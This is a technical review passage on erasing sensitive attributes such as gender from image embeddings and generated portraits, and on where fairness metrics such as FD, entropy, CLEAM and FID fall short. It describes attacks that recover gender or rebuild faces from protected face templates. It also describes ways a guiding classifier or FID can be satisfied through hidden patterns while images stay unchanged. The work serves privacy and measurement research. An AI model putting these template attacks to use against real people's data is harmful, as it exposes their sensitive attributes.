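### Leakage among people with the same hair

Here, conditional leakage means that a probe can still separate the long-haired women from the long-haired men. An overall test can miss this completely.

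Suppose a protected portrait yields a single score for hair length, originally 1 for long and 0 for short. The women's average is 0.8 and the men's is 0.2. An eraser designed to equalize the averages could lower every woman's score by 0.6, if the data contain some other sign of gender for it to use. Both averages are then 0.2, so the best linear probe for gender does no better than one that ignores the score. But long-haired women now score 0.4 and long-haired men score 1, so anyone who knows that a customer has long hair can tell the customer's gender from the score without error.

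He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Take any weighted sum of the features, and suppose it has no conditional leakage on average, so that its mean is $g_1$ for all long-haired people and $g_0$ for all short-haired people, whatever their gender. The women's mean is then $g_0 + \pi_1(g_1-g_0)$ and the men's is $g_0 + \pi_0(g_1-g_0)$. The difference is

$$\beta\,(g_1 - g_0).$$

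Linear protection over the whole population requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the average score no longer depends on hair length. Therefore, when gender and hair length are associated, linear protection cannot hold both overall and within each hair group unless the linear signal for hair length disappears. A similar result holds for full independence. If data are independent of gender but still contain information about hair length, they must reveal gender to somebody who knows the hair length.

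He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings. LEACE, the eraser that equalises the groups' averages, gives overall protection. They also introduced task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalises the averages of men and women separately among people with the same permitted label. Setting it up requires both labels, but it then applies one fixed transformation to every embedding without needing either.

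Their realistic case used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The permitted label was a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without, so the imputation ceiling was 88.6%. The table gives the AUC of the strongest probe for the tube, both overall and among X-rays with the same diagnosis, and the AUC of a linear probe for the diagnosis.

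| Embeddings | Tube, overall | Tube, same diagnosis | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.4% | 87.0% | 90.7% |
| After LEACE | 80.4% | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| After TC-LEACE | 85.7% | 76.7% | 86.5% |

After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 77.1%. The embeddings therefore still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, even though a linear probe scored exactly 50% on the data used to fit the eraser, as it must, and even the strongest probe scored below the ceiling overall.

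TC-LEACE left about the same conditional leakage as the other method and did far less damage to the diagnosis. Its overall leakage was higher, which makes it look worse at erasing, but the extra leakage comes from an association that the diagnosis reveals anyway. Neither method stopped nonlinear probes from recovering the attribute. The estimate also rests on few cases, since each of the five test sets had only 34 X-rays with a tube and no collapsed lung.

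The researchers then tested LEACE on embeddings from four networks, using 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA face photographs. In each pair, one attribute was the permitted label and the other was the sensitive one. After LEACE, the average AUC among people with the same permitted label was between 86.0% and 90.0%, depending on the network. At least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage remained.

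An overall test with a nonlinear probe would have revealed most of that leakage, since the probe scored 86.3% to 90.3%. For most CelebA pairs, then, a test would miss the leakage because its probe was linear, not because it failed to compare like with like. The attributes in most pairs are only weakly associated, and overall and conditional results differ mainly when the association is strong. TC-LEACE's advantage in usefulness also appeared only for strongly associated pairs, and it was not significant across all 85 pairs in the researchers' planned test.

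### Faces that must stay recognisable

Hiding gender is hardest when the person must remain recognisable. Anyone who recognises the person can look up their gender. Even a stranger can infer something about it from the image, because some of the features that make people recognisable also indicate gender. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that networks trained to identify people by their whole bodies retain gender information that a linear probe can detect.

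Osorio-Roig and Rathgeb used this overlap in their 2021 attack on face templates, the embeddings that recognition systems store. Face recognition software tends to give two different people a higher similarity score if they have the same gender. Protected templates must preserve high similarity scores for recognition to work, so they tend to preserve this pattern too. The attacker runs the protection method on a set of faces with known genders, finds the resulting templates most similar to the intercepted one, and guesses the most common gender among them.

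The attack targets two methods: PFRNet, a network designed to separate gender from identity, and PE-MIU, which cuts the template into blocks and shuffles them. The table compares the attack with four ordinary classifiers trained on protected templates, with results averaged over several combinations of face datasets.

| Method | Ordinary classifiers, average | Best ordinary classifier each time | Similarity attack |
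|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | 71% | 76% | 80% |
| PE-MIU | 57% | 63% | 89% |

Judged by ordinary classifiers, PE-MIU is clearly the safer method, but the similarity attack reverses the order. This is presumably because shuffling confuses a classifier that expects each number in its usual place, while PE-MIU's own matching program can cope with the shuffle. For PFRNet the attack adds only a little to what the best ordinary classifier had found, and in one combination that classifier did better than the attack. (Osorio-Roig and Rathgeb had not tuned the classifiers, so better ones might narrow the gap for PE-MIU as well.)

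Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023), in *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, tried to turn PE-MIU templates back into pictures of faces. An attempt succeeded if a recognition system accepted the rebuilt face as the original person. The headline success rate of about 98% applies when PE-MIU has shuffled only a few blocks, for example two of eight. With a full random shuffle, the rate was between 0.08% and 39%, depending on the block size and on how strict the recognition system was. Gender classifiers were right on 49% to 64% of the rebuilt faces, compared with 81% to 89% without protection.

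So the reconstruction is much weaker evidence of a gender leak than the similarity attack. But it shows that the protection depends on keeping the shuffle secret, because an attacker who knew the random seed could put the blocks back in order and recover the original template.

### A neutraliser for chest X-rays

In a chest X-ray, the signs of a patient's sex appear in the same places as the medical content. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained only to detect diseases also encode the patient's age, race and sex.

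In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) tried to edit these signs out of the image. Their generator encodes an X-ray, changes a code for sex or age, and decodes the result. An edit strength of 0 leaves the attribute unchanged, 1 reverses it, and 0.5 is meant to produce a neutral image. A separate network, the "AI judge", then predicts the attribute from the edited image.

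| Strength of the edit | Judge's AUC for sex | Judge's AUC for age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 7.1% |

Even at the neutral setting, much information about sex and age remains. At full strength, the edit flips the attribute, as Solomon and colleagues note, although elsewhere they describe the leakage as almost completely suppressed. Reversing the judge's ranking would give an AUC of 98% for sex.

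The results suggest that the judge was not an adversarial probe, although they describe it as trained to recognise attributes "in both the original and modified X-ray images". A judge trained on fully edited X-rays with the patients' true sexes would have learned the reversal and scored near 100%, but this one scored 1.6%. It probably trained on ordinary X-rays, or on edited ones labelled with the sex that the edit was meant to show. In either case, its 83.2% at the neutral setting sets no upper limit on what an adversarial probe could recover.

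The neutral setting may not produce neutral images either. For one man's X-ray, the judge's probability of "male" fell from 99.6% at strength 0.4 to 19.6% at 0.5 and 0.9% at 0.6. If other X-rays flip just as abruptly but at slightly different strengths, the images at 0.5 are mostly a mix of flipped and unflipped ones, and few are ambiguous.

The average AUC for disease detection fell from 80.2% to 77.6% when sex was neutralised in the training images, and to 76.2% when age was. The gap between the sexes narrowed from 3.1 points to 2.6, but the gap between age groups did not improve. These results come from one collection of X-rays and one training run of the neutraliser.

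### Erase more, or accept what the permitted content implies

One response is to keep erasing and accept a less useful image. To make hair length independent of gender in the hairdresser's app, the system has to show long hair equally often for women and men. It could do this by shortening the hair of 30% of all women and lengthening that of 30% of all men, so that half of each group has long hair. The portraits would then show the wrong hair length for 30% of customers, and no other scheme does better. In general, the error averaged over the two groups is at least $|\beta|/2$. The conditional leak also comes back, because a customer who is known to have long hair but appears with short hair must be a woman.

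Other work has found a similar trade-off. CLOAK identified its "user ID" less accurately when it had to hide age. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information can remain when a concept is completely removed. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) study how to make image generators forget objects. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, they prove under certain assumptions that thorough erasure must damage related concepts in proportion to how much their internal representations overlap with those of the erased concept. None of the thirteen methods they tested combined strong erasure with little damage. One method that almost eliminated its targets, such as "horse", also cut the generation of related things, such as donkeys, by more than 75%.

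Thorough erasure also requires finding every cue. In *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), a vision-language model lists the details in a photograph that give away something private, other networks locate and repaint them, and the model checks the result for more. These steps must be repeated because the model tends to list only the most obvious clues. On photographs that could reveal where they had been taken, the method cut the share that an AI attacker could place to within half a kilometre, from 40.2% to 14.6%. Jin and colleagues did not test gender.

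The alternative is to accept whatever the permitted content implies about the sensitive attribute and remove only the excess. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls the unavoidable part "fundamental leakage". For example, a customer who agrees to reveal her hair length cannot also hide what it implies about her gender. The paper therefore measures how much better an attacker guesses the sensitive attribute with the shared data and the permitted label than with the label alone.

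For a steered portrait, this changes both the target and the test. A portrait that reveals long hair and nothing else should leave a well-calibrated probe 80% confident that it shows a woman, so 50/50 is the wrong target for the sampler. To test the sampler, one would train adversarial probes separately on long-haired and short-haired people. If the excess had been removed, the probes would do no better than chance in either group. TC-LEACE shows that the target is workable for embeddings and linear probes, but He and colleagues do not offer a nonlinear version.

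Settling for this has two problems. Stadler and colleagues note that the fundamental leakage can itself be harmful. They also prove that if some uncertainty about the permitted label always remains, data useful for predicting that label must reveal something beyond it. The extra information need not be about gender, so the proof does not rule out removing the excess for one chosen attribute. But if a face must stay recognisable, there may be almost no excess to remove, because identity already implies gender.

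## What fairness metrics measure and what they miss

Most fairness metrics for image generators are meant to test balancing, where a clearly visible gender does not count as a failure. They can therefore mislead as evidence that gender has been removed.

### Steering a batch towards target shares

Fair Diffusion (Friedrich et al., 2023) and distribution guidance (2024) are early examples of balancing by steering. Fair Diffusion first audits the generator and builds a lookup table of prompts that give lopsided results. When a user enters one of those prompts, the method applies its random text guidance. The steering uses no attribute classifier, so any classifier used to count the results is independent of it.

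Distribution guidance, from Parihar and colleagues, uses a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, to predict the attribute from the generator's internal activations. At each sampling step, the method averages these predictions over a batch of faces and measures how far the average is from the target shares. It then uses the gradient of that distance to adjust every face so that the average moves closer to the target.

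The usual score for such methods is the fairness discrepancy (FD), which is the distance between the target shares and the average classifier output:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \Big\lVert\, p^* - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c(x_i) \Big\rVert_2.$$

Here $p^*$ lists the target shares and $c(x_i)$ lists the probabilities that a classifier gives the groups for image $i$. With two groups and an even target, FD is $\sqrt2$ times the distance between one group's average probability and one half. It is zero for an even split and reaches its maximum of 0.71 when every image belongs to one group. The maximum is 0.82 for three groups and 0.87 for four, also with even targets. Some papers replace the probabilities with hard labels, which are 1 for the most probable group and 0 for the rest.

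*Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) lets the user describe the attribute in words, without labelled examples. For gender, an image-text encoder, a network that turns pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers, processes "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". The difference between the two lists is a direction, and an image's position along it serves as a gender score. The clean-image estimate is blurry early in the run, so the method doesn't give it to the encoder. It uses an adapter, a small network that predicts from the generator's activations what the encoder would return for the finished picture. The adapter is trained once per generator and then works for any attribute.

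At each step, the sampler ranks the batch by this score. If the target is an even split, it pushes the top half towards "woman" and the bottom half towards "man", then ranks the batch again at the next step. This pushes most faces further in the direction they already lean, which is almost the opposite of the entropy push, which moves every face towards the middle.

Steering reduces variety, and another guidance term restores some of it. The sampler adds noise to the clean-image estimate, removes it, and compares the adapter's predictions before and after. Typical images hardly change, so favouring images that change a lot produces rarer faces.

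For the main test, d'Audiffret and colleagues generated 10,000 faces per attribute with a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. They counted the groups with two ResNet-18 networks and FairFace, none of which had guided the steering. The table gives the FD, with the corresponding split between the two groups in brackets.

| Method | Gender | Race (Black or white) | Eyeglasses |
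|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.257 (68–32) | 0.606 (93–7) | 0.666 (97–3) |
| Distribution guidance | 0.043 (53–47) | 0.182 (63–37) | 0.187 (63–37) |
| Debias Anything | 0.008 (51–49) | 0.008 (51–49) | 0.065 (55–45) |

These are good results for balancing, and independent classifiers measured them. Image quality was somewhat worse than with distribution guidance, by 0.6 to 9.3 FID points. At a gentler setting, Debias Anything roughly matched distribution guidance on FD, and its FID ranged from 5 points better to 2 points worse. A competing method that steers towards example photographs reached an FD of 0.001 for gender, which is only half a percentage point closer to an even split than an FD of 0.008.

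On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts for doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, steering reduced the FD for gender, age and race from between 0.56 and 0.75 to about 0.20 each. Most of the remaining gender imbalance came from nurses and receptionists. The unsteered generator almost never draws men in these jobs, and it is hard to guide a generator toward images it hardly ever makes.

The researchers calculated the FD for each job and averaged the four results. Pooling the images first would have hidden much of the problem, because imbalances in opposite directions cancel. In older measurements of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that they cite, nearly all nurses and receptionists were women and most firefighters and doctors were men. The average FD for those four jobs is about 0.59, but the FD for the pooled images would be only about 0.1.

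An FD for one attribute also doesn't measure the balance of other attributes. When d'Audiffret and colleagues steered a smaller face generator to balance eyeglasses, the strongest setting raised the FD for gender from 0.096 to 0.343.

### When the guiding classifier also does the counting

Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026), in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, build on a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1957 for updating beliefs. Applied to portraits, the rule changes how common each gender is but not what the portraits of each gender look like. For an even split, it gives each image the new density

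$$p^*(x) = p(x)\left[\frac{0.5}{p(\text{man})}\,P(\text{man}\,|\,x) + \frac{0.5}{p(\text{woman})}\,P(\text{woman}\,|\,x)\right].$$

The unsteered generator produced men 29.6% of the time. The formula therefore multiplies the density of an obvious man by 1.69 and that of an obvious woman by 0.71. A face at 50/50 gets a weight of 1.20, between the two, so the formula gives ambiguous faces no special weight.

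During sampling, a classifier estimates the two conditional probabilities from the clean-image estimate, and the gradient of the logarithm of the bracket steers the image. A guidance strength of 1, the correct value in theory, gave only 41.1% men, while 2 gave 52.2% and 8 gave 88.9%. At a strength of 2, FD fell from 0.288 to 0.032 and FID improved slightly, from 22.3 to 21.6. Picking a gender at random for each image and steering fully towards it got closer to an even split, with an FD of 0.014, but FID rose to 24.3.

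The classifier that guides the sampler also estimates how many of the unsteered generator's images show men. The paper names no other classifier for the final count, so the reported FD is probably not an independent result.

Razafindralambo and colleagues also used their method to make two attributes independent of each other. In the unsteered images, "male" and "young" had a correlation of −0.54. Steering brought it to 0.005, mainly by reducing the share of young women from 70% to 52% and raising that of older women from 4% to 21%. This is a useful kind of fairness, because knowing that a portrait shows a man no longer helps predict whether he is young. But it doesn't remove either attribute, since both are still visible in the portrait.

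*Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026) avoids the clean-image estimate by generating a complete batch of about 20 faces and averaging a classifier's output over the finished images. The method then measures the distance between this average and the target shares, follows the gradient of that distance back through all the sampling steps, adds a correction to each step, and generates the batch again. About ten rounds are usually enough, and they take roughly 30 to 40 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. A penalty keeps the corrections small to preserve realism.

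On 960 faces per attribute, this reduced the FD from 0.65 to 0.038 for race, from 0.25 to 0.028 for age and from 0.052 to 0.009 for gender. FID also improved in all three cases. By comparison, applying the same batch target to clean-image estimates during sampling left the FD for race at 0.45 and raised FID from 51 to 104.

However, the same classifier guided the sampler and produced these scores. They show that the optimisation worked, but not how many men and women another classifier or a person would count. Suppose a generator draws 70 men and 30 women. The sampler could turn 20 of the men into women, or it could leave them looking like men and add faint patterns that make the classifier label them "woman". The guiding classifier counts 50 women in both cases. In the second case, a viewer still counts 30, so the method has failed even to balance the images.

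The penalty on corrections favours small changes, which could make this more likely. The printed faces are somewhat reassuring, because steering for age visibly changes wrinkles and face shape. An independent count would settle the question. FairFace would be a poor choice for counting race, because Luan and colleagues trained their classifier on labels from a race classifier built by the FairFace team.

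Even without hidden patterns, a target for the batch average doesn't require clear men and women. Let $q_i$ be the probability of "woman" for image $i$, $\ell_i$ its logit, $\bar q$ the average of $q_i$ over a batch of $M$ images, and $\Phi$ the distance that Luan and colleagues minimise, a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an even target, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \ell_i} = \frac{1}{M}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\bar q}{1-\bar q}\right) q_i(1-q_i).$$

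The gradient of an image's entropy has nearly the same form as this formula, but uses the image's own logit instead of the logit of the batch average. The entropy push therefore stops when each image is at 50/50, while the batch push stops once the batch average reaches 50/50, whether the individual images are clear or ambiguous. Until then, the batch push is about 25 times stronger on an image at 50/50 than on one at 99/1, so it tends to move ambiguous faces to one side.

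### Three sets of images with a perfect score

Three hypothetical sets of 100 portraits each have a target of half men and half women. The first has 50 clearly male faces and 50 clearly female ones, the second has 100 androgynous faces, and the third has 100 clearly male faces, each altered with a faint pattern so that the guiding classifier returns 0.5.

The guiding classifier's average output is one half for all three sets, so all three have an FD of zero. But only the mixed set has the gender balance that a balancing method should produce, only the androgynous set hides gender from a viewer, and the set of altered men does neither.

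The table also gives the average entropy per image and repeats both measurements with an independent probe. Its values depend on three assumptions: the classifier and the probe both give the correct gender a 99% probability for clear, unaltered faces, the hidden patterns do not affect the probe, and the probe gives each gender a 50% probability for androgynous faces.

| Set | FD, guiding classifier | Entropy, guiding classifier | FD, independent probe | Entropy, independent probe |
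|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clear men and 50 clear women | 0 | 0.08 bits | 0 | 0.08 bits |
| 100 androgynous faces | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 100 altered men | 0 | 1 bit | 0.69 | 0.08 bits |

Entropy separates the clear men and women from the androgynous faces and the altered men, but the guiding classifier's outputs are identical for those last two sets. An independent probe can separate them, and so can human raters, who would label nearly all the altered men as men and disagree about the androgynous faces. Human ratings are especially useful if the probe resembles the guiding classifier, because the hidden patterns might then work on both.

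The FD can still be zero with hard labels. Real outputs are rarely exactly 0.5, so the classifier would label each altered man as a man or a woman by a small margin. If it gives all 100 a 49.9% probability of "woman", hard labels count 100 men and the FD is 0.71. But if half get 49.9% and the other half 50.1%, hard labels count 50 men and 50 women, and the FD is zero.

D'Audiffret and colleagues used hard labels for the CelebA-HQ faces but average probabilities for Stable Diffusion. They convert the remaining gender imbalance among steered receptionists to 77% women, but the same average could come from somewhat feminine faces that the classifier each scores at about 77%. The doctors and firefighters shown in the paper look clearly male or female, so about 77% of the receptionists probably do look like women. The entropy of the individual predictions would have confirmed this.

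None of these measurements uses a true label from outside the images. If the androgynous faces were redrawn from portraits of real people, only an adversarial probe could test whether faint traces of those people's genders remained.

### Errors in the count

Even without steering, a classifier's mistakes distort the measured shares. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, describe the effect with a simple formula. Let $p$ be the true share of women, $a_0$ the classifier's accuracy on women and $a_1$ its accuracy on men. The classifier counts the women it gets right and the men it gets wrong, so

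$$\text{observed share} = a_0\,p + (1-a_1)(1-p).$$

Suppose 90% of the images show women, and the classifier is right about 95% of the women and 90% of the men. It labels 85.5% of all images as women correctly and another 1% by mistake, for a total of 86.5%.

Such errors can reverse a comparison. With the same classifier, a generator that draws 50% women would appear to draw 52.5%, and one that draws 47.1% would appear to draw 50%, so the less balanced generator would get the better FD.

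The correction, called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), solves the formula for the true share:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed share} - (1-a_1)}{a_0 + a_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, $(0.865 - 0.10)/0.85$ recovers the 90%. The division also magnifies random errors in the count, here by about 18%, so a less accurate classifier needs more images for the same precision.

To test the correction, Teo and colleagues compared the classifiers' counts with labels assigned by people. These people labeled about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, generated with prompts that began "A photo with the face of". The table gives some of the results for gender.

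| Images | Classifier | Women, by human labels | Women, by classifier | Women, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The most worrying result is from VGG-16, which classified 80% of women and 92% of men correctly. Its errors made a generator that produces almost two women for every man look nearly balanced. The FD calculated from its count would be about 0.05, but the true value is 0.20. Across both face generators and two attributes, gender and black hair, the uncorrected shares had an average relative error of between 8% and 10%, which the correction reduced to about 1% or less.

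The wording of the prompt mattered even more than the choice of classifier. According to the human labels, 22.6% of the images generated from "one person" showed women, compared with 54.8% for "a person". The FD for one neutral prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the FD for another.

Teo and colleagues point out that some earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, less than the smallest measurement error they found for the face generators, which was about 5%. This casts doubt on those improvements but doesn't refute them, because when the same classifier scores two methods, much of its error affects both alike, and the comparison is more reliable than either score. The classifier is most likely to rank the two methods in the wrong order when both are close to balance.

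CLEAM measures the classifier's accuracy on real photographs and assumes that it is about the same on generated images. Teo and colleagues found this to be a good approximation for ordinary generated images. Steering can break the assumption because it may change the images that the classifier gets right. CLEAM can correct the classifier's ordinary errors, but not the errors that steering causes. If the classifier from the earlier example labels half of the 100 altered men "woman", CLEAM corrects 50% to 47.1%, although the true share of women is zero.

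*Debias Anything* uses CLEAM to correct the gender and eyeglasses counts on CelebA-HQ. CelebA-HQ has no race labels, so d'Audiffret and colleagues could not estimate the race classifier's accuracy and left that count uncorrected. They did not correct the Stable Diffusion results either. The correction matters for scores as low as theirs. Their gender classifier correctly identified 98.9% of women and 96.8% of men, so it would count 51% women in a balanced set, giving an FD of 0.015. That is almost twice the 0.008 they report after correction.

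They suggest also using the correction during sampling, so that the sampler targets the true shares instead of the counted ones. This would require knowing the classifier's accuracy on steered images, and that accuracy could change as the sampler adapts.

### Image quality is a separate question

Papers on debiasing usually report FID alongside a fairness score to show that steering has not ruined the images. FID cannot show that an attribute is gone. A generator that perfectly reproduced the distribution of real photographs would have an FID of zero, but gender would still be as readable in its images as in the photographs.

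FID can also reflect how evenly groups are represented. D'Audiffret and colleagues compare their images with reference photographs that contain equal numbers of each group, and they note that better balance alone would then lower FID. A drop in FID after steering may therefore come from more equal group shares rather than better individual images.

Razafindralambo and colleagues used steering to change a measurement, FID, without visibly changing the images. FID uses features from an image network called Inception. The researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish Inception's features for real images from those for generated ones, and steered the generator to make the features look more real. On a collection of face photographs, FID fell from 20.1 to 12.9.

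The best results came from steering only at the very end of sampling. With that setting, even the most different pairs of steered and unsteered images looked almost the same, and another quality measure, CMMD, got slightly worse. Steering over more of the run visibly changed some images, mostly in the background, and improved CMMD.

Although this experiment did not involve hiding an attribute, it resembles the case of the altered men. In both, a score from one network improves while a viewer can find hardly any difference. FID fell even when the researchers compared the faces with photographs not used in the steering. New reference images therefore do not make a test independent if the measuring network stays the same.

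### The metrics side by side

The table compares the main metrics as tests of whether S can still be detected. The balanced error rate (BER), a probe's average error on the two groups, appears three times because its meaning depends on which images the probe trains on. Downstream gaps measure how differently a model trained on the generated data treats real people from each group. $D_{\text{fair}}$, from Lin and colleagues, compares the generated average with the averages of the two groups.

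| Metric | What it needs | What it detects | How it can be satisfied while S stays readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness discrepancy | A classifier and target shares | Too many or too few images of a group, by that classifier's count | Show obvious members of each group in the target shares, or shift the classifier's average with hidden patterns |
| Average entropy per image | A classifier, but no true labels | Images that the classifier assigns to a group with confidence | Make only this classifier undecided, or keep a slight but consistent difference between the groups' scores |
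| BER, probe trained on real photographs and tested on steered images | An independent probe and true labels for the steered images | Usual signs of S that still match the labels, or match them in reverse | Leave signs that are unusual in ordinary photographs, or usual signs that contradict one another |
| BER, probe trained on steered images and tested on real photographs | Labels for both sets | Whether the images teach a model to recognise S in real people | Leave contradictory signs that cancel on real photographs, or generate poor images |
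| BER, probe trained on steered images and tested on other steered images | True labels, and different people in the training and test sets | Any sign of S that this probe can learn from the available data | Leave signs that are too faint or complex for the probe, or that need more training data |
| Downstream gaps | A prediction task, and real people with known outcomes and known S | Unequal decisions by a model trained on the generated data | Leave S visible but unrelated to the outcome, so that the model does not learn to use it |
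| $D_{\text{fair}}$ | The averages of the generated data and of both original groups | A generated average that is closer to one group than to the other | Mix equal numbers of typical members of both groups |
| FID | Reference photographs and the Inception network | Loss of realism or variety, and shares that differ from the reference set | Reproduce ordinary photographs, in which S is easy to read |

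Low downstream gaps may be enough if the images are used only as training data, but they do not protect a real person whose portrait has been redrawn. Suppose a company generates faces of invented people to train a program that detects smiles. Nobody's privacy depends on hiding the gender of these faces, and leaving it visible may help the program learn to recognise smiles on both men and women. The company should check that the program works equally well for real men and real women. It should also check that the program is accurate overall, since one that guesses at random would have no gap either.
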